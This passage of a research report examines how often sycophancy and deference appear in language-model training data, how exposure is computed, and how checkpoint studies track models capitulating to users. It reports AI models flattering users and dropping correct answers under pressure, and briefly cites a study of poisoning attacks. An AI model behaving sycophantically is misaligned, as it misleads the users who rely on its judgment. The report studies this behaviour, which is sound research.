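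Researchers tried to use activations to find the preference pairs responsible for a model's sycophancy. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's activations from the preferred answer's and compared the result with the change that preference training had made in the model. Removing up to 60,000 of the closest matches, out of about 260,000 pairs, did not reduce the sycophancy.

They also trained on the half of the data in which one large model wrote every preferred answer and one small model wrote every rejected answer. The resulting sycophancy rate was 35%, but it was 0.6% when they swapped the labels so that training favoured the small model's answers. Both runs used the same texts, so measuring the sycophancy in each text could not explain the difference. This result applies to preference training, which learns from the contrast between preferred and rejected answers. Pretraining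 has no rejected answers, so a text's content should matter more there.

### When the directions form

Researchers scoring pretraining text may want a direction from a model that has seen only pretraining. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour from 17 snapshots of Olmo 3. Pretrained models don't reliably follow instructions, so the team described a character called Alex who had the trait and let the model continue the text.

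The researchers could extract working directions within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The earliest directions had a cosine of only about 0.3 with those at the end of pretraining, an angle of more than 70 degrees. That is still far more similar than chance, since random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have a cosine near zero. The directions changed most at the beginning and then settled, and even early directions could steer the finished assistant. Results were broadly similar with another model, Apertus 8B.

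A direction from a pretrained model is therefore a reasonable choice for scoring pretraining text, as long as it comes from a late snapshot. Researchers could also build it from ordinary prose. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted directions for evil from descriptions, dialogue and narration, and each direction could strengthen the trait in the other two kinds of text. This suggests that the directions are not tied to one format, though it doesn't show that scores are comparable between formats.

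The four traits emerged at different times. Evil levelled off after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute this order to how common and how simple each trait is in the training text. However, they didn't measure frequency or simplicity, so humour could be common but hard to learn.

### Estimating frequency from the model alone

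If things that are common in the pretraining data leave a clearer trace in a model, researchers might be able to estimate their frequency from that trace. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) tried this with facts. They tested how well a linear function could capture relations such as the one between a musician and an instrument, for example by turning the model's representation of "Miles Davis" into its prediction of "trumpet".

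The formula worked better for relations whose terms appeared together more often, with a correlation of 0.82. For OLMo-7B, it worked almost perfectly once the pairs of terms in a relation appeared together about 1,000 times on average. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. These thresholds held at any point in training.

Merullo and colleagues then trained a statistical model to predict how often a term appeared from how well the formula worked. On relations it had not seen, its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count about 70% of the time. It did little better than a simple baseline at predicting how often two terms appeared together. A statistical model trained on OLMo's results and applied to GPT-J had 65% of its estimates within a factor of ten, compared with 31% for guessing the average.

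Some estimates were far off. The constellation Boötes appears 2,817 times, but the estimate was 974,550. Princess Diana appears 27,094 times, but the estimate was 5,826 when the question was about Prince William's mother and 131 when it was about Prince Harry's.

This method would be difficult to extend to traits. Merullo and colleagues could train their predictor because they had accurate counts for thousands of terms, and they left other kinds of relation to future work because those are harder to count. No such counts exist for traits. Deference also has no pair of terms like "Miles Davis" and "trumpet" on which to test a formula. Researchers could make up for the missing counts by training models on corpora with known amounts of many traits, but that would be expensive.

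The estimates would also be imprecise. If an estimate of 0.1% is accurate to within a factor of ten, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1%. At best, the method might identify traits that are extremely common or extremely rare.

### Turning scores into a share

Using labelled text is more practical. As with other detectors, people would label a sample of passages at each level of the score, and researchers would weight the results by the number of passages at that level. Yang and colleagues don't report such labels.

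The calibration has to be separate for each format. In this invented example, people have labelled forum comments and assistants' replies for flattery.

| Score | Share of forum comments | Of these, flattering | Share of assistants' replies | Of these, flattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 0.1% | 20% | 1% |
| Middle | 18% | 1% | 50% | 3% |
| High | 2% | 10% | 30% | 8% |

Flattery appears in about 0.46% of the forum comments (0.8 × 0.1% + 0.18 × 1% + 0.02 × 10%) and 4.1% of the replies. Applying the rates from the replies to the forum scores would give 1.5%, more than three times the correct figure.

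The labels also show whether the score is useful. If flattery were equally common at every score level within a format, the score would be tracking something other than flattery, and researchers could ignore it and use the labels alone.

Each trait also needs its own calibration. *Neural Transparency* (2025) found that projections for different traits fell on very different scales, even after adjusting for the length of each direction. A higher average score for flattery than for humour would therefore not show that flattery was more common.

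Measuring how strongly a text expresses a trait requires a different kind of calibration. Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* that a single projection measures strength poorly. They had a model rewrite answers at seven levels, from strongly opposed to the user to strongly sycophantic, and kept only the internal features that rose steadily with the level. Politeness, hedging and positive wording changed only modestly across the levels, so the features were less likely to reflect style. Such features might work better than a single direction in a corpus, but converting their values into the share of text that expresses the trait would still require labelled web text.

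Building a detector may not require many labeled examples. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) argues this for probes, simple classifiers trained on activations, using tests that included spam detection. Estimating prevalence takes more labels, because with only ten positive examples in a random sample, the standard error would be about a third of the estimate, however well the probe worked.

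## How often does a model meet the trait during training, and does its behaviour follow?

Researchers can use simple arithmetic to work out a model's exposure to a trait from the trait's prevalence in the corpus, if they know which text the training run skipped or repeated. Predicting behaviour from exposure is much harder. For example, in one open model, yielding to a user's opinion more than doubled during the first 4 billion tokens of mid-training, after nearly 6 trillion tokens of pretraining.

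### From prevalence to exposure

Exposure is a sum over all the sources in the training data:

exposure = Σ (distinct tokens in the source × passes × prevalence in the source)

"Passes" is the average number of times training goes through the source, so it is 0.5 if the developers use half of the source once. Prevalence here is the share of the source's tokens that express the trait. In this invented example, a trillion-token corpus contains web pages and a small collection of advice conversations, which the developers repeat four times.

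| Source | Distinct tokens (billions) | Passes | Prevalence | Exposure (billions of tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 990 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.99 |
| Advice conversations | 10 | 4 | 10% | 4.00 |
| All | 1,000 | | 0.2% | 4.99 |

The conversations hold 1% of the tokens but supply 80% of the exposure to the trait. The trait makes up 0.2% of the corpus but 0.48% of the tokens the model processes (4.99 of 1,030 billion). If the true prevalence in the conversations were 5% rather than 10%, total exposure would be 40% lower, whereas halving the prevalence in the web pages would lower it by only 10%. Researchers with a limited labelling budget should therefore spend much of it on small sources where the trait is common and which are repeated during training.

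Duplicates can count in the formula as extra tokens or as extra passes, but not as both. If a page appears five times in the training files, the model trains on the same text five times, even if the developers describe the run as a single pass.

The formula also gives every encounter equal weight. A seventh reading of a page probably teaches a model less than the first, and text from the end of training may affect the finished model more than text from the beginning. A token count is even less informative for preference training, because swapping the preferred and rejected answers can reverse the effect on sycophancy, as Blank and colleagues found.

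### What Olmo 3 processed

Olmo 3's developers published enough detail to fill in two of the three terms. The table uses figures from Ettinger and colleagues to compare the pretraining pool with the training mix.

| Source | Pool (billions of tokens) | Mix (billions of tokens) | Average passes | Share of pool | Share of mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8,140 | 4,510 | 0.55 | 87% | 76% |
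| Academic PDFs | 972 | 805 | 0.83 | 10% | 14% |
| Code | 137 | 409 | 3.0 | 1.5% | 6.9% |
| FineMath (mathematical web pages) | 34.1 | 152 | 4.5 | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| arXiv papers | 21.4 | 50.8 | 2.4 | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 | 2.5 | 0.68 | 0.04% | 0.04% |

FineMath's share of the training mix is seven times its share of the pool. It is one of the two collections in which Gandhi and colleagues counted habits such as checking a result. A habit that appeared only in FineMath would be seven times as common in the training mix as in the pool.

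Training repeats some web pages much more than others, which an average doesn't show. Ettinger and colleagues first removed duplicates, which cut 38.7 billion web documents to 9.7 billion. They then deliberately repeated pages that a quality classifier scored highly. In their example, training skips the bottom 40% of pages and repeats the top 5% seven times.

The classifier's examples of high-quality text included chat data, such as WildChat and the synthetic conversations in UltraChat, so pages that resemble a helpful assistant's replies may score well and get repeated. Suppose a trait makes up 1% of the text in the top 5% of pages and 0.1% of the rest, and that training uses the pages between the top 5% and the bottom 40% once. The trait would make up 0.145% of the pool but 0.45% of the training text. Nobody has published such a measurement for deference, so the real effect could be much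 smaller or go the other way.

Topic weights also affect how often a model meets the trait. The developers chose them by training many tiny models on different mixtures and predicting which mixture would do best on benchmarks. The chosen weights strongly favoured science and software, so other topics make up less of the training data, probably including the personal conversations in which people often defer.

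Mid-training used a very different mix of 100 billion tokens. About 27% was web text. The rest included synthetic mathematics, code, question-and-answer pairs and three kinds of text that Ettinger and colleagues had mostly kept for this stage:

- Flan's instruction tasks (5.0 billion tokens)
- example conversations and instructions from the Tülu 3 fine-tuning data (1.1 billion)
- written-out reasoning from other models (about 8.3 billion)

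The developers removed the usual chat markup from the Tülu 3 data and separated the messages with blank lines, so a search for that markup would miss these conversations.

Even if 5% of the Tülu 3 tokens expressed deference, they would add only about 55 million tokens of exposure. The pretraining mix would supply slightly more than that if just one token in 100,000 expressed deference. By the formula, pretraining probably gives the model far more exposure to deference than these conversations do.

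The number of passes can also differ between models in the same family. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes mid-training mixes of 50, 100 and 300 billion tokens for the earlier OLMo 2. The 100-billion mix repeats the Stack Exchange questions and answers twice, and the 300-billion mix repeats them four times. The 7-billion-parameter model used the 50-billion mix, and the 13-billion-parameter model used the 300-billion mix. The developers made the smaller model by averaging three copies trained on the same text in different orders, so its number of passes is slightly ambiguous.

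Later training stages add more exposure, and their sizes vary widely. In the three models that Yang and colleagues studied, fine-tuning supplied far more examples than preference training.

### When models start to yield

If behaviour simply followed exposure, a model's tendency to yield should change as it processes more of the relevant text. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured yielding in 741 checkpoints (versions saved during or after training) from 30 open model lineages, including 504 checkpoints from pretraining.

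Each test starts with a short moral account. In one, the narrator replaces the chocolate chips in a friend's cookies with peanuts because the friend is deathly allergic to nuts. The researchers write the model's first verdict themselves, either "wrong" or "acceptable", and run both versions. A user then responds with an opinion, a challenge such as "Are you sure?" or a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. Fixing the first verdict makes checkpoints easier to compare, but some reversals then correct a bad answer.

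Huang and Cai measure two things:

- **Capitulation** is how much more often the model drops its first verdict after an opposing opinion or a challenge than after the neutral remark.
- **Deference** is how far the second verdict follows the user's opinion, whichever verdict came first. It is half the difference between the probability of "wrong" when the user says "wrong" and when the user says "acceptable". The highest possible score is therefore 0.5.

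Capitulation is closer to what this report has called deference, since it requires the model to give up a position.

In Olmo 3 7B, capitulation to an opposing opinion rose from 0.24 at the end of the main pretraining stage to 0.59 after 2,000 steps of mid-training. Deference rose from 0.21 to 0.43. Capitulation to bare challenges rose later, from −0.03 at step 2,000 to 0.17 at step 4,000. Deference to an opinion in a single message, with no earlier verdict to abandon, stayed at about 0.33.

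About two-fifths of the rise in capitulation came from the model changing its verdict less often after a neutral remark. At the end of pretraining, it changed 46% of its verdicts after the neutral remark. Adding the capitulation score to that rate gives about 70% after an opposing opinion. By step 2,000, the two rates were about 32% and 91%. When the user agreed with the first verdict, the model almost never changed it. This looks more like learning how a conversation works, including that a reply should respond to what the other person just said, than like a new willingness to please.

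Other lineages developed differently. K2-Horizon 3.7B already deferred and capitulated at its first measured checkpoint, so whatever caused this behaviour happened earlier. The model showed no lasting trend over 53 checkpoints in pretraining and mid-training. Apertus v1 8B's scores stayed low through 15 trillion tokens, although its pretraining data included instruction-style sources. Its capitulation score was 0.10 before fine-tuning and 0.27 after.

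Across 29 lineages, capitulation typically rose or fell by 0.11 between the base model and the released one. For Olmo 3 7B, the version trained to reason at length capitulated more than the base model, and the ordinary assistant capitulated less. So in most lineages, post-training adjusted a tendency to capitulate that the base model already had.

### Do base models really give way?

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, reached a partly different conclusion from 13 checkpoints in five lineages. They asked multiple-choice questions and measured how far a claim such as "I think the answer is B" shifted the model's answers. All the base models gave some weight to such claims, and more to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger who is usually wrong. But when a user objected to an answer without naming an alternative,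 the base models mostly kept their answers. All the post-trained models changed their answers more often than their base models did.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Huang and Cai's largest effects came from users who stated an opposing opinion, and Yao and colleagues also found that the Llama 3.1 base model changed its answer on about half the questions when the user named another answer. Olmo 3 showed no extra capitulation to bare challenges until partway through mid-training. It had trained on instructions and conversations by the time its developers released it as a "base" model, so a base model may have already trained on a good deal of text meant to make it behave like an assistant.

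Some of the apparent deference in base models is also repetition of an option mentioned in the prompt. Yao and colleagues included a control sentence that only mentioned an option, such as "One of the listed options is B." It produced between half and all of the shift that a professor's endorsement did. In the base models, the odds of the named answer were roughly 2.7 times higher with a professor's or a user's opinion than with this control.

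They also show why the rate at which a model changes its answers is a poor measure of how much it has learned to defer. A model switches only if

push ≥ lead

where the lead is how much more probable the model finds its own answer than the suggested one, measured on a logarithmic scale, and the push is how much of that lead the suggestion removes. A push of 2 overturns a lead of 1 but not a lead of 5. Post-training made leads 2 to 20 times as large, so models often changed their answers less in a single message even though the suggestions moved them just as much. Someone comparing exposure with answer changes could conclude that a model had unlearned deference when it had only become more confident.

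### What a corpus-wide average misses

Mid-training covered about 100 billion tokens in 47,684 steps, so its first 2,000 steps covered about 4.2 billion, or 0.07% of what Olmo 3 had already processed. If the sources were evenly mixed, those steps included about 260 million tokens of Flan and Tülu 3 data. Even if every one of those tokens expressed deference, which is far from true, deference's share of all the training text so far would have risen by about 0.004 percentage points. A corpus-wide average would therefore have barely changed while capitulation more than doubled.

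Apertus is a counterexample to the obvious explanation, because its pretraining data included instruction-style text but it did not show a similar jump. The text may have been too scattered, too early in training, or of the wrong kind, but Huang and Cai did not test these possibilities.

An average also can't explain which questions a model yields on. Two assistants, Hermes-3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct, come from the same 8-billion-parameter base model, so they share all of its pretraining exposure. On the peanut story, an opposing opinion raised Hermes-3's probability of changing its verdict from 0.12 to 0.94, but raised that of Meta's model only from 0.49 to 0.60. In general, the questions on which a base model yielded most were a poor guide to those on which its released version yielded most. The model saved after preference training was a much better guide. A good estimate of pretraining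 exposure might help predict how much a model yields on average, but probably not which questions it yields on.

### Why timing doesn't identify the documents

The Tülu 3 conversations could explain the jump in Olmo 3, since they were added when it occurred and contain the right kind of exchange. But the developers added many other sources at the same point, including synthetic mathematics, multiple-choice questions rewritten from Reddit posts and reasoning from other models. They also lowered the learning rate during this stage, which changes how the model learns from any text. Huang and Cai say that they identify when changes occur during training but do not isolate an ingredient that causes them.

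The jump appears when the conversation has plain "User" and "Assistant" labels. The early checkpoints failed a basic comprehension test with the formatting that the finished assistant uses, so a similar jump can't be confirmed in that format.

Ettinger and colleagues have already run roughly the right experiment. They mid-trained one model on an intermediate version of the mix and another on the same number of tokens without the instruction data and reasoning traces. The model trained on the full mix averaged 50.7 on their benchmarks, against 48.8 for the other, but they did not report sycophancy. Testing such a pair of models for capitulation would show whether the instruction data and reasoning traces together affect it. Separating the effects of the two would take another run, and finding the responsible documents would take many more.

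### The dispute over forum dialogue

The idea that ordinary web text makes models sycophantic predates these measurements. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues gave models a short biography of a user who stated an opinion and then asked whether the model agreed. Larger models sided with the user more. The amount of reinforcement learning from human feedback made little difference, and even models with none showed the effect. Perez and colleagues suggested that this might be expected, because web text contains conversations, such as those on Reddit, between people with similar views.

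The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist found this surprising, because the prompt contained no evidence that this particular assistant shared the user's opinions, and a well-calibrated base model should not have been so sure that it did. Nostalgebraist ran the questions about language research on OpenAI's models and reported the results in a 2023 post, *openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size*. The base model davinci agreed with the user 53.7% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and larger base models were not clearly worse. A commenter with access to the GPT-4 base model reported 56.7%. Two of OpenAI's fine-tuned models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were clearly sycophantic, and in an earlier run each had agreed more than 90% of the time.

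The discussion ruled out some simple explanations. Perez pointed out that the two analyses might use different statistics, but switching to his statistic made little difference. Changing the end of the prompt to match the original moved davinci only to 56.7%. Perez also confirmed that the Anthropic models had no undisclosed prior training on polite assistant conversations. Another commenter suggested that the result depended on the training data and the prompt, since people mostly agree on some websites and mostly argue on others.

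Neither Perez nor nostalgebraist measured how often people in the pretraining text agree when someone states a view and asks for theirs. Perez's explanation depends on this opportunity rate. Without it, the explanation was a plausible guess, and nostalgebraist's results could show only that it didn't hold for OpenAI's models.

Evidence from 2026 somewhat supports Perez. Yao and colleagues found that every base model they tested deferred to a claim in the prompt. Olmo 3 deferred to opinions in a single message before its instruction-heavy mid-training began, so ordinary pretraining text appears to be enough for that behaviour. But these results don't show that like-minded forum users are the source. Some of the effect comes from merely mentioning an answer, and the human Reddit replies that Yang and colleagues scored were less sycophantic than average pretraining text, by their imperfect measure.

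Apertus and K2-Horizon differed greatly before any post-training, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's base models could have differed too. This supports nostalgebraist's doubts about treating sycophancy as a general property of base models. The three small models in Yang and colleagues' study sided with the user on 71–72% of opinion questions after pretraining, well above OpenAI's figures.

Yao and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement in this field comes from confusing deference to a claim with capitulation in conversation. Their argument is convincing for many studies, but it can't resolve this dispute, because nostalgebraist reran one of Perez's own tests. The difference more likely comes from the models or their data, and both companies keep their training data private. Researchers could still measure the agreement rate in an open corpus, weight each source by the number of times it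 is repeated in training, and check whether models trained on that corpus agree about as often. A corpus rate near 55% would make the forum explanation hard to defend for a model that agreed 90% of the time.

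## How does the choice of proxy distort comparisons of frequency with learnability?

The dispute over forum dialogue concerns one trait. To test whether models generally learn common traits more readily than rare ones, researchers need to measure many traits, and each may need a different proxy. Measurement errors can weaken the observed relationship between frequency and learnability, reverse it, or make one appear where none exists.

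### Studies of facts and pictures

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, compared frequency with learning for trivia questions. To estimate how often the answer to a question about Dante's birthplace appeared in the training data, they used software that matches names to people and places to count the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a large open model, correctly answered 25% of questions with about 10 matching documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000.

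The document counts were rough. The researchers read one matching document for each of 300 questions, and only 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question. Another 27% had something relevant, so precision was about 60% if those count as matches. The relationship between document counts and accuracy still held when the researchers deleted the matching documents for a sample of questions and trained a new model on the remaining text. Its accuracy fell most on questions that had originally had many documents. People who could read the relevant text did best on the rare questions, so those questions weren't simply harder.

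Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, applied the same idea to 4,029 visual concepts, such as goldfish, and 34 models that recognise or generate images. They searched for each concept in the training images with an automatic tagger and in the captions with a word search, then counted the images where both methods found it. Each tenfold increase in the count came with a roughly constant gain in performance. The trend held when they used images alone or captions alone, and at three settings of the tagger.

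These counts probably missed many images. One model trained on CC-3M, a dataset of about 3 million images, was 5% accurate on concepts the search never found and 14% accurate on concepts with 1 to 10 images. For the largest model trained on LAION-400M, a dataset more than 100 times as large, the figures were 60% and 59%. Either the search overlooked many images or the model generalized to those concepts from related ones, so a count of zero doesn't mean the model had nothing to learn from.

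Later work mostly supports the link between frequency and learning for facts. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) found that model size and topic frequency together explain 60% of the variation in how well 16 models recall scholarly references. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), frequency was the strongest predictor of whether a model learned updated facts in further pretraining. *NanoKnow* (2026) reports that accuracy more than doubled between rare and frequent answers, though not in a smaller model.

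*MemoReason* (2026) found no clear relationship between how common real names were in the training mix and how much worse a version of Olmo 3 answered questions about a document when invented names replaced them. The correlation was −0.10, with a 95% range of −0.25 to 0.03. This is weak evidence against the earlier results, because the paper measured a different outcome and a name can be common even if the facts in the document are not.

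### Two meanings of learnability

Learnability can mean how quickly learning improves as examples accumulate, or how many examples a model needs to reach a given level. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, used the first meaning. They modelled the probability that a model recalls a fact as

1 − (*L*₀ + *x*₀ / (1 + *x*)^α)

where *x* is the number of sentences that mention both halves of the fact. *L*₀ is the error that no amount of exposure removes, *x*₀ sets the error at zero exposure, and α is the learnability, which controls how fast the error falls. The best fit had *L*₀ at 0 and *x*₀ at 0.88, and α ranged from 0.084 to 0.120 across eight small models. With α at 0.1, accuracy is 12% with no occurrences and 56% with 1,000.

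All eight models trained on the same Wikipedia text, so Christoph and colleagues could compare them using a single set of counts, and any counting errors were the same for every model. In a comparison between traits, the errors differ from trait to trait because each trait has its own detector.

### Random error flattens the slope

Suppose that a trait's learning score *y* depends on *x*, the base-10 logarithm of its true frequency:

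*y* = *a* + *bx*

Researchers don't observe *x*. They observe *w* = *x* + *e*, where *e* is a random error unrelated to *x* and *y*. The slope of the best-fitting line through their data is the covariance of *w* and *y* divided by the variance of *w*. The error adds nothing to the covariance, which remains *b* Var(*x*), but it does add to the variance. The measured slope is therefore

*b* × Var(*x*) / (Var(*x*) + Var(*e*))

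The fraction after *b* is the attenuation factor. If the standard deviation is 1 for true log frequency and 0.7 for the error, the factor is 1 / (1 + 0.49), or 0.67. A learning score that actually rises by 10 points for each tenfold increase in frequency would appear to rise by only 6.7 points.

An error of 0.7 on this scale means that a typical count is wrong by a factor of five, which is plausible for deference. The factor also depends on how much the traits differ in frequency.

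| Standard deviation of the error | Factor if true log frequency has a standard deviation of 1 | Factor if it has a standard deviation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

A study of traits that are about equally common could therefore miss most of a real effect. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025) explains that errors in the learning score don't cause this bias. They do make the slope less certain.

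Researchers can estimate the attenuation factor by measuring every trait with two instruments. If the instruments' errors are independent and equally large, the factor equals the correlation between the two sets of log frequencies, and researchers can correct the measured slope by dividing it by that correlation. If the instruments share errors, the correlation will be too high and the correction too small.

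Another method, simulation-extrapolation, adds more random error to the data to estimate what the result would be with none. In the example above, adding as much random error again would reduce the slope from 6.7 to 5.1, and adding the same amount once more would reduce it to 4.0. Extrapolating from these slopes back to zero error gives 10. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026), a study of interviews, used this method to test whether errors by LLM judges had weakened its results. A few predictors stopped being statistically significant, but the most important one stayed the same.

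### A constant overcount makes a trait look hard to learn

A proxy's errors can be systematic. Suppose a topic proxy for deference flags 1,000,000 documents with a precision of 0.2% and misses nothing, so 2,000 documents express deference. If the model has learned deference as well as it learned a fact that appears in 2,000 documents, the two are equally learnable. But a chart that uses the proxy's count would show deference at 1,000,000 documents, so deference would seem to need 500 times as many examples as the fact.

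The size of this error depends on both kinds of mistake that a detector makes:

counted frequency / true frequency = sensitivity / precision

If the proxy found only half the deferential documents, deference would look 250 times harder to learn instead of 500. A narrow phrase list has the opposite effect. With 90% precision and 1% sensitivity, its count would be about 1/90 of the true number of examples, so the trait would look 90 times easier to learn than it is. Treating the 9.30% of text flagged by Tice and colleagues' blocklist as the frequency of misaligned AI would overstate that frequency and make misalignment look harder to learn than it is.

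On a base-10 logarithmic axis, overcounting a trait by a factor of 500 moves it 2.7 units to the right. If every trait were overcounted by the same factor, the whole line would shift but keep its slope. Kandpal and colleagues' 60% precision therefore does little harm if it is similar for common and rare questions. The distortion also depends on which meaning of learnability the researchers use.

Comparing one trait with a curve fitted to facts is riskier. With α at 0.1, Christoph and colleagues' formula predicts a score of 59% after 2,000 examples and 78% after a million. If a trait had 2,000 examples but the proxy counted a million, a score of 59% would make the trait as learnable as the facts, yet it would appear to fall 19 points short.

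Large differences in learnability can also be real. Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, added sentences illustrating particular grammar rules to a small model's training text. About 30 sentences raised accuracy on one rule from 37% to 72%, while about 3,000 left accuracy on another below the 50% expected from guessing. A hundredfold gap between two traits is therefore a reason to check the counts, but it doesn't prove they are wrong.

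### Unequal precision can reverse a ranking

In this invented example, each search finds every real case but has a different precision.

| Trait | Hits | Precision | Real examples | Learning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI self-description | 100,000 | 50% | 50,000 | 60 |
| Boasting | 300,000 | 10% | 30,000 | 52 |
| Deference | 1,000,000 | 1% | 10,000 | 40 |
| Quiet sarcasm | 3,000,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 | 25 |

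The more frequent a trait truly is, the better the model has learned it. Ranking the traits by hits reverses their order, so researchers who plotted hits would conclude that models learn rare traits best.

The pattern is plausible because a search broad enough to catch a vague trait usually gets more hits and a lower precision. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) saw this in *LMEnt* when they searched Wikipedia for mentions of people, places and other things. A case-sensitive search for the main name had a precision of 84%, which fell to 27% when they used a case-insensitive search for every known alias. A more elaborate method, which also used links and worked out what phrases such as "the team" referred to, stayed above 97%.

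Udandarao and colleagues may have run into a mild version of the problem. On two datasets, performance dipped for the most common concepts. Many of these were words with several meanings, such as "watch", "bear" and "fly", or broad categories such as "dog". They suggest that this ambiguity explains the dips.

Correcting each trait's count separately, for example with the Rogan-Gladen formula, would restore the right order in the table. Applying one average precision to all four traits would leave the order wrong, because it multiplies every count by the same number.

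### Strict counts for facts, loose counts for styles

Researchers might want to know whether frequency matters as much for styles of behaviour as for facts. They would probably count facts by looking for pairs of names, and styles by using a classifier or a topic proxy. Suppose the true gain is 10 points per tenfold increase in frequency for both, and true log frequency has a standard deviation of 1 in both groups.

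| | Typical counting error | Standard deviation of the error | Attenuation factor | Measured gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | factor of 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.96 | 9.6 points |
| Styles | factor of 16 | 1.2 | 0.41 | 4.1 points |

The researchers would find that frequency matters more than twice as much for facts as for styles, but the whole difference comes from the proxies. If the style counts were also too high on average, styles would seem to need more examples than they do. Together, these errors could easily lead the researchers to theorize that models learn facts by repetition and styles in some other way.

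A good test is to count facts with a proxy as loose as the one used for styles. If the slope for facts falls to about the level for styles, the difference in proxies could explain the gap. Kandpal and colleagues checked their method in a similar way, by recounting only the documents that mentioned the subject of the question, or only those that mentioned the answer. Both counts still rose with accuracy overall. But among questions where the two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, neither count was related to accuracy. The looser counts had tracked accuracy only because common names tend to appear together more often.

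Gottesman and colleagues compared several counts and also found that the number of passages containing both subject and answer tracked accuracy best. Wikipedia page views, a common proxy for how well known something is, tracked it less closely.

Two careful counts of the same thing can give different answers. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked models the same questions using different names, such as "Pelé" and "Edson Arantes do Nascimento". They counted how often the training text mentioned a person or thing under any name, and how often it used the exact name in the question. The table shows how strongly each count correlates with the accuracy of the largest OLMo 2 model, after controlling for the other count.

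| Name in the question | Mentions under any name | Mentions under that exact name |
|---|---|---|
| Main name | 0.11 | −0.03 |
| Alternative name | 0.07 | 0.11 |

The exact wording appears to matter little in questions about main names, but more than the total in questions about alternative names. These correlations are all small, but a similar problem could arise in work on traits. A model might learn deference from customer-service emails and show it mainly in similar exchanges. A count of deference in all its forms might then predict the model's behaviour poorly, even if the count was perfectly accurate.

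### When the count depends on the outcome

The hardest errors to notice are those related to how well the model learned each trait. Suppose four traits each appear in 1% of passages, and researchers label the text with the model they are studying. Suppose also that the model recognises a trait more often the better it has learned it, and produces no false positives.

| Trait | True share | Learning score | Share of cases the model recognises | Measured share |
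|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 1% | 80 | 80% | 0.8% |
| Hedging | 1% | 60 | 60% | 0.6% |
| Boasting | 1% | 40 | 40% | 0.4% |
| Deference | 1% | 20 | 20% | 0.2% |

Every trait is equally frequent here, so frequency can't explain differences in learning, yet the measured correlation between frequency and learning is perfect. The error could also be reversed, because an agreeable model that mislabels deference as courtesy would make a well-learned trait look rare.

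Using a different model as the labeller removes the most obvious cause, but the same error can arise in other ways. If researchers draft phrase lists from a model's own outputs, the lists will be better for traits the model expresses often. Directions in the model's activations may also be cleaner for traits it has learned well, so scoring text with them would detect more of those traits.

A labeller's high overall accuracy does little to prevent distorted comparisons. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulated a drug study in which the true effect was 1.0. A labeller with random errors produced an estimate of 0.62. Another labeller was more accurate overall but tended to miss side effects in patients who had taken the drug, and it produced an estimate of 0.37. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) likewise warns that LLM annotators' errors are often systematic enough to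 weaken, exaggerate or reverse a relationship.

### Number or share?

Even with a perfect count, researchers have to choose between the number of examples and their share of the training data. Within one training run, the choice doesn't change the ranking, because every share is a count divided by the same total. It matters when they compare models trained on different amounts of text. For example, ten thousand deferential documents are 1% of a million documents but 0.001% of a billion.

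The evidence is mixed. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents, rather than their share of the training data, largely determined whether models of different sizes learned a narrow behaviour.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* that whether a model learns facts can depend on the share of the training text that contains them. They trained a 70-million-parameter model on a mix of web text and 320,000 invented biographies. When biographies made up 20% of the text, the model memorized almost none of them, even after training on each one about 3,000 times. Its accuracy began to improve steadily only once the share passed about 30%. A 410-million-parameter model trained with four times as many biographies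 went from near-zero accuracy at a share of 30% to about 80% accuracy at 40%.

Gu and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity. Storing a biography takes up capacity that the model could use to predict web text better, and the benefit of storing it depends on how often it appears. Below a certain frequency, the model always gains more by using that capacity for web text. Consistent with this, the models memorised more when the researchers kept only a random subset of the biographies, so that each one appeared more often.

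The two findings are compatible if a single narrow behaviour takes up so little capacity that it barely competes with anything else. It's unclear which case a trait such as deference resembles, because it might need only a simple adjustment that applies everywhere or might consist of thousands of habits for different situations.

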